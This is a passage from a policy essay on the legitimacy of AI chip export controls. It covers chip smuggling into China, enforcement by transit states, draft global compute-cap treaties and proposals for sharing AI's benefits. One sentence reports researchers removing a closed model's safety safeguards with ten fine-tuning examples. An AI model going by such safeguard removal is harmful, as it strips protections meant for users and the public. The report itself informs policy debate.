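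These chips also rely on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 processor found a computing die made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on its output. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

SMIC can probably make enough of the computing dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

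Lithography is the longest-lasting obstacle. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which produced the required light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines before the end of the decade. Until then SMIC has to rely on older machines and will fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

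Chinese companies don't seem to be buying Huawei's chips out of principle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points to large orders for Nvidia chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Huawei doesn't have much of a price advantage either. If its Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 provides more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, although the two chips may be level on memory speed.

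The Chinese government has behaved differently from the companies. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it. Being denied chips can't by itself explain why Beijing restricted one that was on offer. Beijing may have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei, or to avoid relying on a supplier that could stop selling again, and Chinese regulators said they suspected hidden security flaws in the chip. A sense of injustice could have strengthened each of these motives, but a government that thought American controls were legitimate and merely expected them to return would have had the same reasons to refuse.

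### How many chips have been diverted?

Nobody knows how many controlled chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the equivalent of 660,000 H100s for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch's median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Both estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses.

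Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started with public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced that total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it on the assumption that investigators and journalists had found only about a quarter of the trade, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers selling such chips in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The weak point is the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud and allowed to range from 10 to 80 per cent.

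In one of the largest cases, American prosecutors have accused people working for the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. They allege in the indictment that at least $510 million worth reached China. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested the owner of a server business in California in another case, involving $300 million, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court.

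The accused in both cases worked in the American computer industry, so resentment of American power seems an unlikely motive for their alleged conduct. Money is a better explanation, since Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

The timing of smuggling also follows legal supply. In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers then brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months. When Washington lifted the restriction in July, black-market demand appeared to fall, though Epoch AI isn't sure whether it recovered after Beijing discouraged H20 purchases. The controls were no fairer in August than in May, but Chinese companies' expectations of being able to buy chips legally had changed.

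### Do the transit states help?

Third countries are the better test, because Malaysia and Singapore can buy chips for themselves and lose mainly some Chinese business by enforcing the rules. Washington also needs their help with enforcement. By press accounts, a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2024.

Singapore has prosecuted people under its own law. In November 2026 it brought 41 charges against a Chinese executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Five people and six companies now face charges in that case.

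Its best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, the cloud company accused of sending chips to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites found about 86,000. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. The company says its business is lawful, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

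American officials opened their investigation in 2024, and in June 2025 they and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed. By mid-November 2026 they had disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, replied that his government would continue its own inquiry into breaches of Singaporean law (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026)). He helps Washington without accepting that American rules bind Singapore. A government that doubts another state's authority but wants its chips may not be able to do more.

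Malaysia has been slower. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged that some importers had re-exported chips and announced a law that would make data centres declare their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he also said the government had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. His ministry soon began checking whether Speedmatrix had re-exported chips, and by the end of the month he was referring questions about a police investigation to the home minister. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's equipment had left the country. After the United States blacklisted the companies involved, the government prepared a warning about them to data centres (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres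 on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

Malaysia's planned law is unusual in requiring data centres to declare only chips that fall under American export controls, so the American list will decide which chips the law covers. The ministry had no information on the data centres' Chinese customers in late November, and the government doesn't expect to put the bill to parliament before 2027 (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026)). Malaysian operators had never had to report their customers, and most have promised them confidentiality, which may help explain what American officials could call foot-dragging. The government also has a financial reason to be cautious, since data centres made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

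There is little sign of resentment in any of this. No transit state has announced, as the African governments did over Libya, that it would stop cooperating because the rules were unjust. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Malaysia's controls of July 2025 followed American pressure, which suggests that fear and self-interest were enough to get at least formal cooperation.

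Washington has also delayed enforcement. It added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Washington had held off listing more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, to avoid angering Beijing. If transit states do less than they could to enforce the rules, one reason may be that they have seen Washington enforce them only when convenient. Franck's theory of legitimacy treats such inconsistency as a defect in a rule, and reactions to it are the most plausible way for perceived legitimacy to affect enforcement.

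### How much can unfairness explain?

Being denied the technology explains most of the evasion and substitution that anyone has measured. Smuggling rose when legal supply shrank, and Chinese companies ordered Nvidia chips when they could. China's chip programme began years before the AI controls, and South Korea, which did not share India's grievance against the suppliers, built a rocket engine much as India did. Ambition and fear of being cut off explain most of the rest, including Beijing's restrictions on the H20. Perceived unfairness may have made China's programme more popular at home and easier to fund, but there is no good evidence that China would be making noticeably fewer chips if it thought the controls legitimate.

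A fairer regime would therefore probably do little to reduce smuggling into China, because the smugglers would still earn the same margins. The strongest remaining argument for the claim is that officials in third countries who think a rule unjust can do the minimum to enforce it without saying so. Useful evidence would include how quickly customs offices answer American requests, how many inspections they allow and how often they open a case without being asked. Governments don't publish such figures by country in a form that can be compared with officials' opinions of the controls, and there seems to be no survey of those opinions.

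The November rule may allow a partial test. Researchers could compare how much Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia cooperate over the next few years with how much unlisted countries such as the Philippines do. The comparison would still leave some doubt, because listed countries have a reason to resent Washington and also a strong reason to please it.

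## Would limits that bind the supplier states themselves answer the objection?

Several researchers have drafted treaties that would cap compute for every member, including the supplier states. No supplier state has accepted such a cap so far.

1. A rule is discriminatory if its makers are exempt from it.
2. A compute cap on every state leaves nobody exempt.
3. So a compute cap on every state is not discriminatory.

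The first step is roughly right, although some exemptions are justified. Police officers may carry guns that other people may not, because they need them to enforce the law. A supplier state could claim a similar exemption only if it used its largest AI systems to protect everyone, or ran them much more safely than others would. But rule-makers can discriminate without exempting themselves. The United States could obey a cap and still make it easier for Microsoft than for a Malaysian company to equip a data centre in Johor.

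Whether a limit would answer the objection depends on what it covers. A limit on training runs would apply in California as well as in Jakarta, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security could still decide who buys chips. Companies might keep the large models they trained before the limit began, and a few governments might reserve the power to change it.

A limit that exempts nobody doesn't by itself answer the objection, because equal rules can have very unequal results. The novelist Anatole France mocked the law for forbidding rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, a rule that burdens only the poor. A cap on very large training runs would at first burden the rich instead. It would stop American and Chinese companies from doing what they have planned, while forbidding Kenyans something that none of them can afford. Kenya would be harmed later if it became rich enough to compete but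 was barred from doing so, or if it missed out on useful models that nobody could legally build.

### What three drafts would bind

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban every member from training a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025, so the limit would constrain them immediately. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000, in a declared and monitored facility.

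These limits would bind the United States as much as Thailand. Under the draft, even trade in chip-making equipment between members would need the consent of a council that would at first consist of the United States and China. China could therefore veto the sale of an ASML machine to an American factory.

Members could keep using the models they had trained before the agreement, but could train them further with no more than 10^23 operations. MIRI would allow continued use because developers have already published many of these models and nobody could recall every copy. But that reason doesn't apply to models that companies have kept private. Their owners would still have models that no newcomer could legally build, much as the five nuclear powers kept their weapons under the NPT.

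*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same ceiling of 10^24 operations but closes this loophole. Members would have to ban the possession and use of all systems above the ceiling, including existing models, for both civilian and military purposes. This treats early and late developers more equally, but it would mean switching off models that many people already use.

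*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a worldwide threshold, possibly starting at 10^25 operations. Chips would help enforce the limit. For example, each chip could have a budget of operations, and once it ran out, the owner would have to ask an authority for a new licence.

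That threshold would apply to everyone, but other parts of the scheme would give the suppliers more power. Chip-producing governments, such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would agree how many chips to make. A council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would sort buyers into classes and limit how many chips each could have. The G7 has no developing countries as members. Suppliers could thus accept the same training limit as everyone else while gaining international backing for something like the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers.

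Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their proposed production quotas to those of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. The comparison is awkward for them because OPEC's quotas help keep up the price importers pay. For a country like Kenya, where cost is already the main obstacle, more expensive chips could be a worse barrier than the current controls.

### Four kinds of limit compared

A hypothetical example shows how much the kind of limit matters. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, with 70 in the supplier states, 15 in China and 15 in all other countries together. Suppose also that each group would double its compute in five years if nothing stopped it. The table shows the distribution of compute after those five years.

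| Limit | Suppliers | China | All others | Suppliers' lead over all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 30 | 30 | 110 |
| On importers only, at today's level | 140 | 15 | 15 | 125 |
| Freeze for everyone at today's level | 70 | 15 | 15 | 55 |
| One ceiling on the largest training run | 140 | 30 | 30 | 110 |
| Gradual convergence: suppliers stop at 70, the other two groups may each grow to 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

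A limit on importers alone is discriminatory in exactly the way the objection claims. The suppliers start with almost five times as much compute as all the others together and end with more than nine times as much. A poor state that holds 0.1 of the 15 units stays at 0.1 while the suppliers double their compute.

A freeze caps every state at what it already has. The rule is the same for everyone, but it makes today's ranking permanent. The suppliers' lead is half what it would be without any limit, so the poor state falls less far behind. That state still has 0.1 units, though, and can lawfully get more only if another state gives up part of its allowance.

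A single ceiling on the size of training runs doesn't change how much compute each state has, and how much it helps a poor state depends on how high it is. By MIRI's assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second during training. If the ceiling were 10^24 operations, a country with 1,000 of these chips would need about 12 days to train the largest model allowed. A company with 100,000 could do it in under three hours and could train far more such models, but not a bigger one. If the ceiling were 10^27, the company would need about four months and the country 32 years. So a low ceiling lets smaller states train new models as large as the leaders can, while a high one mostly restrains the leaders from racing each other.

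The ceiling on training runs doesn't reduce the suppliers' advantage in running models, which also takes a great deal of compute. Under the MIRI draft, the council could also restrict the world's yearly output of AI chips to replacements and a "modest expansion", which would nearly freeze the total number of AI chips.

Only convergence promises an end to the inequality, which Tannenwald thinks the NPT needs to be fair. After another five years of doubling, China would have 60 units and the others would together have 60, against the suppliers' 70. But states that are allowed to grow still have to pay for chips and electricity. The others are nearly 190 countries, and Germany, India and the Gulf states would probably account for most of their growth. The poor state might reach 0.2 units. Chips could become cheaper for it if the suppliers' own companies stopped expanding, although chipmakers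 might then invest less.

Dividing compute by population would help poor states much more. The five suppliers have about 7 per cent of the world's people, so their share of the original 100 units would fall from 70 to 7. None of them seems likely to agree to that. Convergence also works against the purpose of a cap if large amounts of compute are dangerous in themselves, because more states would hold large amounts. Neither MIRI nor Miotti proposes convergence.

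### Battleships in a fixed ratio

States have tried unequal limits like this before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of such ships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The MIRI team cites the treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what strong states already have, because the parties had to scrap dozens of large warships.

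The limits were reciprocal but unequal, roughly following the existing strength of the fleets. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because he thought Japan would lose a shipbuilding race against a much richer country. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

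Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. They had calculated that Japan needed 70 per cent of American strength to defend its own waters, and they resented the lower rank. At the end of 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, then demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for the leading navies. Britain and the United States refused. Britain had an empire to defend and the United States had two coasts, so equal fleets would have made Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

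The treaty held back battleship building for more than a decade, so unequal limits can work while the weaker side prefers them to a race. In the example above, however, a freeze would leave China with 21 per cent of the suppliers' compute, far below the 60 per cent that Japan came to reject. Japan had also negotiated its own ratio, which most importing states could not expect to do. Governments can disagree about what equality means, too. In the argument over a common limit, Japan wanted as many ships as its rivals, which wanted equal security with different numbers of ships.

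### Who would enforce a cap on the United States?

A cap on suppliers is of little use to other countries if nobody can check that the suppliers comply. The naval treaty had no inspectors, and Japan built cruisers well over the agreed size. If a compute treaty largely exempted the suppliers from inspection, as the NPT exempts the nuclear powers, importing states would have to trust that the suppliers were keeping to the limits.

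The MIRI draft would open American data centres to inspection. Developers would have to show the treaty's technical staff their code and training data for every training run above 10^22 operations. A Chinese inspector would also have to approve these runs, so an American company would need Beijing's consent to train a fairly small model. The main inequality is that foreign inspectors could have less physical access to sites that matter to national security. MIRI admits that other members might think this unfair. Most of the large sites like this would presumably belong to the United States and China.

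Remote checks could spare companies some of this intrusion, but probably not soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. Tamper-resistant counting of operations inside the chip has no working prototype. By one estimate, leading firms would need up to four years to develop it, and it would take another four to spread widely enough. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers got that result with cooperating operators. Power use alone isn't enough to tell a training run from a climate simulation.

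Inspectors could show that the United States had broken the cap, but they couldn't force it to stop. In MIRI's draft, the council of the United States and China decides whether a member has broken the rules, and it acts only by consensus, so either government could block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of its own sites. The draft would let members use force as a last resort against a state that was building superintelligence, but nobody could credibly threaten to bomb data centres in the United States.

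In practice, the penalty would be China resuming its own large training runs. Mutual restraint of this kind has worked before. The START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. It can also fail, as it did in 2019 when the United States left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, saying Russia was cheating. Only a rival of similar strength can impose this penalty, so Brazil would have to rely on China.

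The other suppliers have some leverage. The Dutch government could in theory tell ASML to stop servicing machines that make chips for a country over the cap. But if that country were the United States, neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan would be likely to use its leverage, because the United States is the Netherlands' most important military ally and Taiwan depends on American weapons.

The suppliers' promise could prove as weak as the nuclear powers' duty to disarm under Article VI of the NPT. A fixed cap that binds everyone from the same day would be harder to evade than a duty to negotiate. Miotti provides one, but his clause on ending an AI arms race closely follows the wording of Article VI, and he leaves the inspection agency and the rules for inspections to later negotiations "in good faith". If those talks stalled, members would have a cap that nobody could check.

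Importing states could protect themselves by accepting restrictions only after inspectors had confirmed that the suppliers' largest data centres complied. They could also insist that the treaty expire after a few years unless they renewed it. This would preserve the leverage that the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up in 1995 by agreeing to extend that treaty indefinitely. MIRI's agreement would also last indefinitely.

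A member that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. The clause is the same for every member, but nobody could make the United States obey it. The MIRI team mentions two stronger safeguards that it left out of the text. Washington and Beijing could each install switches to shut down the other's chips, or members could place key equipment in third countries, which could seize it if its owner withdrew. The second safeguard would give some smaller states real power over the suppliers, so there is good reason to expect the suppliers to refuse it.

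### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The US and Chinese governments are far from any such agreement. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested leaving chip exports to separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

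When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese account). Even this modest step needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were bad enough to report to each other.

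Bessent described the agenda again on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). No limit on compute appears in the reports of the September summit or of this speech. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Six days after Bessent spoke, BIS announced its new controls on remote access.

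Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks current relations may not allow much more than the September results. He told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. China would have to give up that hope under a freeze. A ceiling on training runs would take away much of the United States' lead, which the MIRI team lists among the drawbacks of its own proposal.

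### Would a cap agreed by two powers be fairer to the rest?

A cap agreed by Washington and Beijing would improve on the present controls in some ways. Both would be bound by it, and each would have a reason to expose the other's cheating. The rules would be harder to dismiss as a way of helping American companies. Malaysia and Singapore would escape much of the pressure to choose a side, because the two powers would be asking them for the same thing. And if very large training runs threaten everyone, people in countries outside the talks would be safer too.

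Countries outside the supplier group would still have had no part in setting the limit. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, seems to recognise this difficulty. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. The Geneva talks on the NPT, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together, are a discouraging precedent.

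The MIRI team expects a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state, "even if some are reluctant", with sanctions available for those that refuse. The joining states' consent would be weak evidence of legitimacy, since a country refused chips by one power could no longer turn to the other. Buchanan and Keohane also look for continuing consent, which democracies outside the council would have little opportunity to withhold, because the council could amend the treaty without them and ignore their proposed amendments.

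Some countries would have less freedom than they have now. A university in Bangalore can currently train whatever it likes on 16 H100s. Under MIRI's rules, a run there that lasted more than about a week would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The Indian government could not block a run in California or Beijing.

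## Can sharing the benefits of AI make unequal access acceptable?

A freeze on compute would leave the suppliers with most of the existing compute, and current chip controls leave companies in some importing states waiting for licences. Several researchers propose compensating states with restricted access through benefit-sharing, which would give them a share of AI's gains as compute, use of models, money or training. The NPT contains a similar bargain, since Article IV promises help with peaceful nuclear energy.

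People who favour sharing disagree about why the suppliers owe it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two reasons. One is that everybody bears some of the risk from AI, so everybody should get some of the benefit. The other is that sharing is one side of a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, which roughly amounts to paying countries for their genetic resources. If the first reason is right, the suppliers owe a country like Malawi a share even if it signs nothing, but if sharing is only a deal, Malawi gets what it can bargain for, which may be very little.

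Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend a version of the first view. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, humanity's shared stock of knowledge and global economic injustice. They admit that none of these arguments is enough on its own. The human rights argument, for example, loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and few of those needs depend on AI yet. They also distinguish the claim to benefit from any right to a say in how a technology is governed. If they are right, a generous share of the benefits could give importing states what they are owed materially without answering their complaint about control.

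### Six things to share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort ways of sharing AI's benefits by whether states receive the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or a share of the profits. To judge control, it helps to divide these further and ask who could take each one back.

| What a state receives | Who can withdraw it | Cost to the giver | Main risk |
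|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nobody can easily recall them, but the maker can stop repairs and software updates | High | The recipient resells them, or breaks the agreement and keeps them |
| Rented compute | The provider or its government, within minutes | High while chips are scarce | Dangerous training runs, though the provider can watch for them |
| Access to a company's model | The provider or its government, within minutes | Low for each use, high for a whole country | Misuse, and reliance on one company |
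| Open models | Nobody, once people have downloaded them | Nothing per copy, but the developer loses sales | Users remove the safeguards |
| Money | The giver, by stopping payments | As much as it chooses | Officials misspend it |
| Training | Nobody | Low | Trainees emigrate, or use their skills for weapons |

Few of these benefits help much on their own. Chips are useless without electricity and engineers. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. Training helps a country less when the people it trains emigrate, and by one count they cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. Money is the most flexible, because a government that needs clinics more than chips can spend it on clinics.

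AI models that anyone can download, and that suppliers cannot then take back, have come mostly from companies, for commercial reasons. The Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, while under American export restrictions. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, considers open models one of the most viable routes to a national AI capacity for countries without much compute. These countries can run the smaller versions on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, concedes that openness also lets users strip out the safeguards. However, he reports an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model with ten examples and less than $0.20, using the company's paid customisation service.

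Sharing might also turn out to be unnecessary for all but the best models. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. If prices keep falling like that, nearly everybody will be able to afford older models. But Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that a month of moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost $18, or about 17 per cent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Gomes adds that cheap access does not end dependence, because a country that stops needing foreign chips may start needing a foreign company's platform instead.

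### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, made the best-known proposal to combine sharing with control. His *Chips for Peace* (2024) asks the United States and its democratic allies to make three commitments together. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. And they would use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undermining the first two commitments.

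The commitments support one another. Sharing compensates poorer members for the burden of regulation and makes the package look more legitimate, while the threat of losing chips keeps members compliant. Most states could join if they accepted the terms. The states likely to gain most from AI would be obliged to contribute. Recipients would choose among subsidised models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what these commitments contain.

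He does not say how much anyone would pay, and he admits that nobody yet knows what a just scheme would look like. He also points out that under any such bargain, a state might accept chips or a copy of a model, leave the agreement and keep what it had received. He therefore wants sharing that empowers recipients and also survives their defection. These aims conflict, because a supplier protects itself against defection by keeping the power to withdraw what it has shared, and that power makes the recipient dependent.

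Other writers have proposed similar exchanges. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative", in which members would pool money to develop or buy AI systems and distribute them to countries that companies neglect. Belfield's proposed agency would also share benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing mostly as a way to attract signatories to a safety treaty, though it acknowledges other reasons for sharing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could win agreements it wants by offering money, or monitored use of models that companies keep private.

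A government that shares the benefits of AI to win signatures will give most to the states whose signatures matter most, which probably means India and the Gulf states will get far more than Malawi.

### What anyone has paid so far

In September 2024 *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a global fund for AI. Governments and companies would contribute money and equipment, and the fund would help countries without their own resources get compute, data and tools for training and testing models. It would aim for a minimum level of access, well short of equality. Secretary-General António Guterres suggested in 2025 that the fund start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he asked for $3 billion.

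That sum would buy about 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or power. xAI's Memphis cluster had slightly fewer chips when it opened, and the fund would have to divide its chips among more than a hundred countries. The money would go further if the fund subsidised rented compute and open models.

Actual spending has been smaller. Dennis and colleagues list a partnership led by the US State Department, which pledged $100 million in 2024 for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced another $100 million for AI projects in Africa. A foundation called Current AI, which supports open and public-interest AI, started at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya in 2024,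 but they expect a return on it. Dennis and colleagues judged in 2025 that no existing scheme was large or inclusive enough to count as comprehensive benefit-sharing.

Promises to share profits have been even less reliable. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI had a similar rule that capped investors' returns and sent the excess to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments have not been much more reliable. According to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

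### Is the American export programme benefit-sharing?

Washington's main offer to other countries is commercial. President Trump ordered a programme to export American AI in Executive Order 14320, and the Commerce Department invited companies to form consortia, each offering a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) reports 78 applications. On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia in what it now calls the American SI Exports Program (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments and customers as a "menu". The chosen consortia get diplomatic support, faster export licence reviews and priority for federal financing. Companies have been able to apply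 for single deals since 30 November.

Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* describes how officials choose export packages. The Commerce Secretary must find that a package serves the American national interest, and officials presume that it has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Applicants must name their target countries and the foreign competition there. A proposal is stronger if American involvement could persuade a buyer not to choose Chinese technology. A poor country where no Chinese company is bidding is therefore a weaker target, however great its need.

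Dennis and colleagues define benefit-sharing broadly, as efforts to "support and accelerate" international access to AI's benefits, including through export finance. The American programme could meet that definition. It fits the idea of giving restricted states a share of the gains much less well, because a buyer who pays full price receives only what it paid for. A cheap federal loan would include a real transfer, but the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million for sales of AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023.

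The buyer gains from the trade, or it wouldn't buy. Whether that gain compensates for the chip controls depends on what the buyer could have done without them. On the day it named the consortia, the Commerce Department also announced the licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. A Brazilian hospital that buys an American package may therefore get through the licensing queue faster, but the same department created that queue. Dennis and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which a leading state restricts a technology that would have spread through the market, then relaxes the restriction in exchange for agreements that preserve its lead. There is no evidence that the department planned the two announcements together. Even so, faster relief from a new burden is not a share of AI's benefits, and Kenya, which needs no licence, gains nothing from it.

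American critics worry instead that the AI exports programme will only approve deals that companies would make anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft. Importing states would gain nothing from it either if it only approved such deals.

American officials are open about why they want to share AI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the under secretary for international trade said that continued American leadership depends on exporting AI to allies. CNAS (2025) advised Washington to help other countries get useful AI applications partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning powerful computing that those countries control themselves. A country might be happy with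 this, since most of its citizens want working software more than a national data centre. But its supplier would be offering the applications partly to make it less interested in having its own compute.

### Atoms for Peace

The United States has offered a dangerous technology to the world before. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The proposal did not restrain the United States, whose own nuclear arsenal grew more than tenfold by 1960.

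The IAEA opened in 1957, but it never became the uranium bank that Eisenhower described. The United States preferred agreements with one country at a time, which let it choose the recipients and terms. It trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors to more than two dozen countries. Many of the reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs, and the United States has spent decades converting them to safer fuel and bringing the uranium home. It also supplied heavy water for the Canadian-supplied reactor in which India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

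The IAEA's own technical cooperation programme does more for poor countries than reactors would. It now helps about 150 countries, mostly with health, farming and safety. In Zanzibar, for example, it helped wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads a cattle disease, by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

The weakness of the IAEA's technical cooperation programme is its funding. All IAEA members must contribute to the regular budget, which pays for inspections, but contributions to the technical cooperation fund are voluntary. The fund's target was roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s. Developing countries have long demanded resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". O'Keefe, who treats the IAEA as a useful precedent, acknowledges that some people in the Global South think its programmes have fallen short of their promises. The help isn't strictly a reward for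 giving up nuclear weapons, since Pakistan receives it despite never having joined the NPT.

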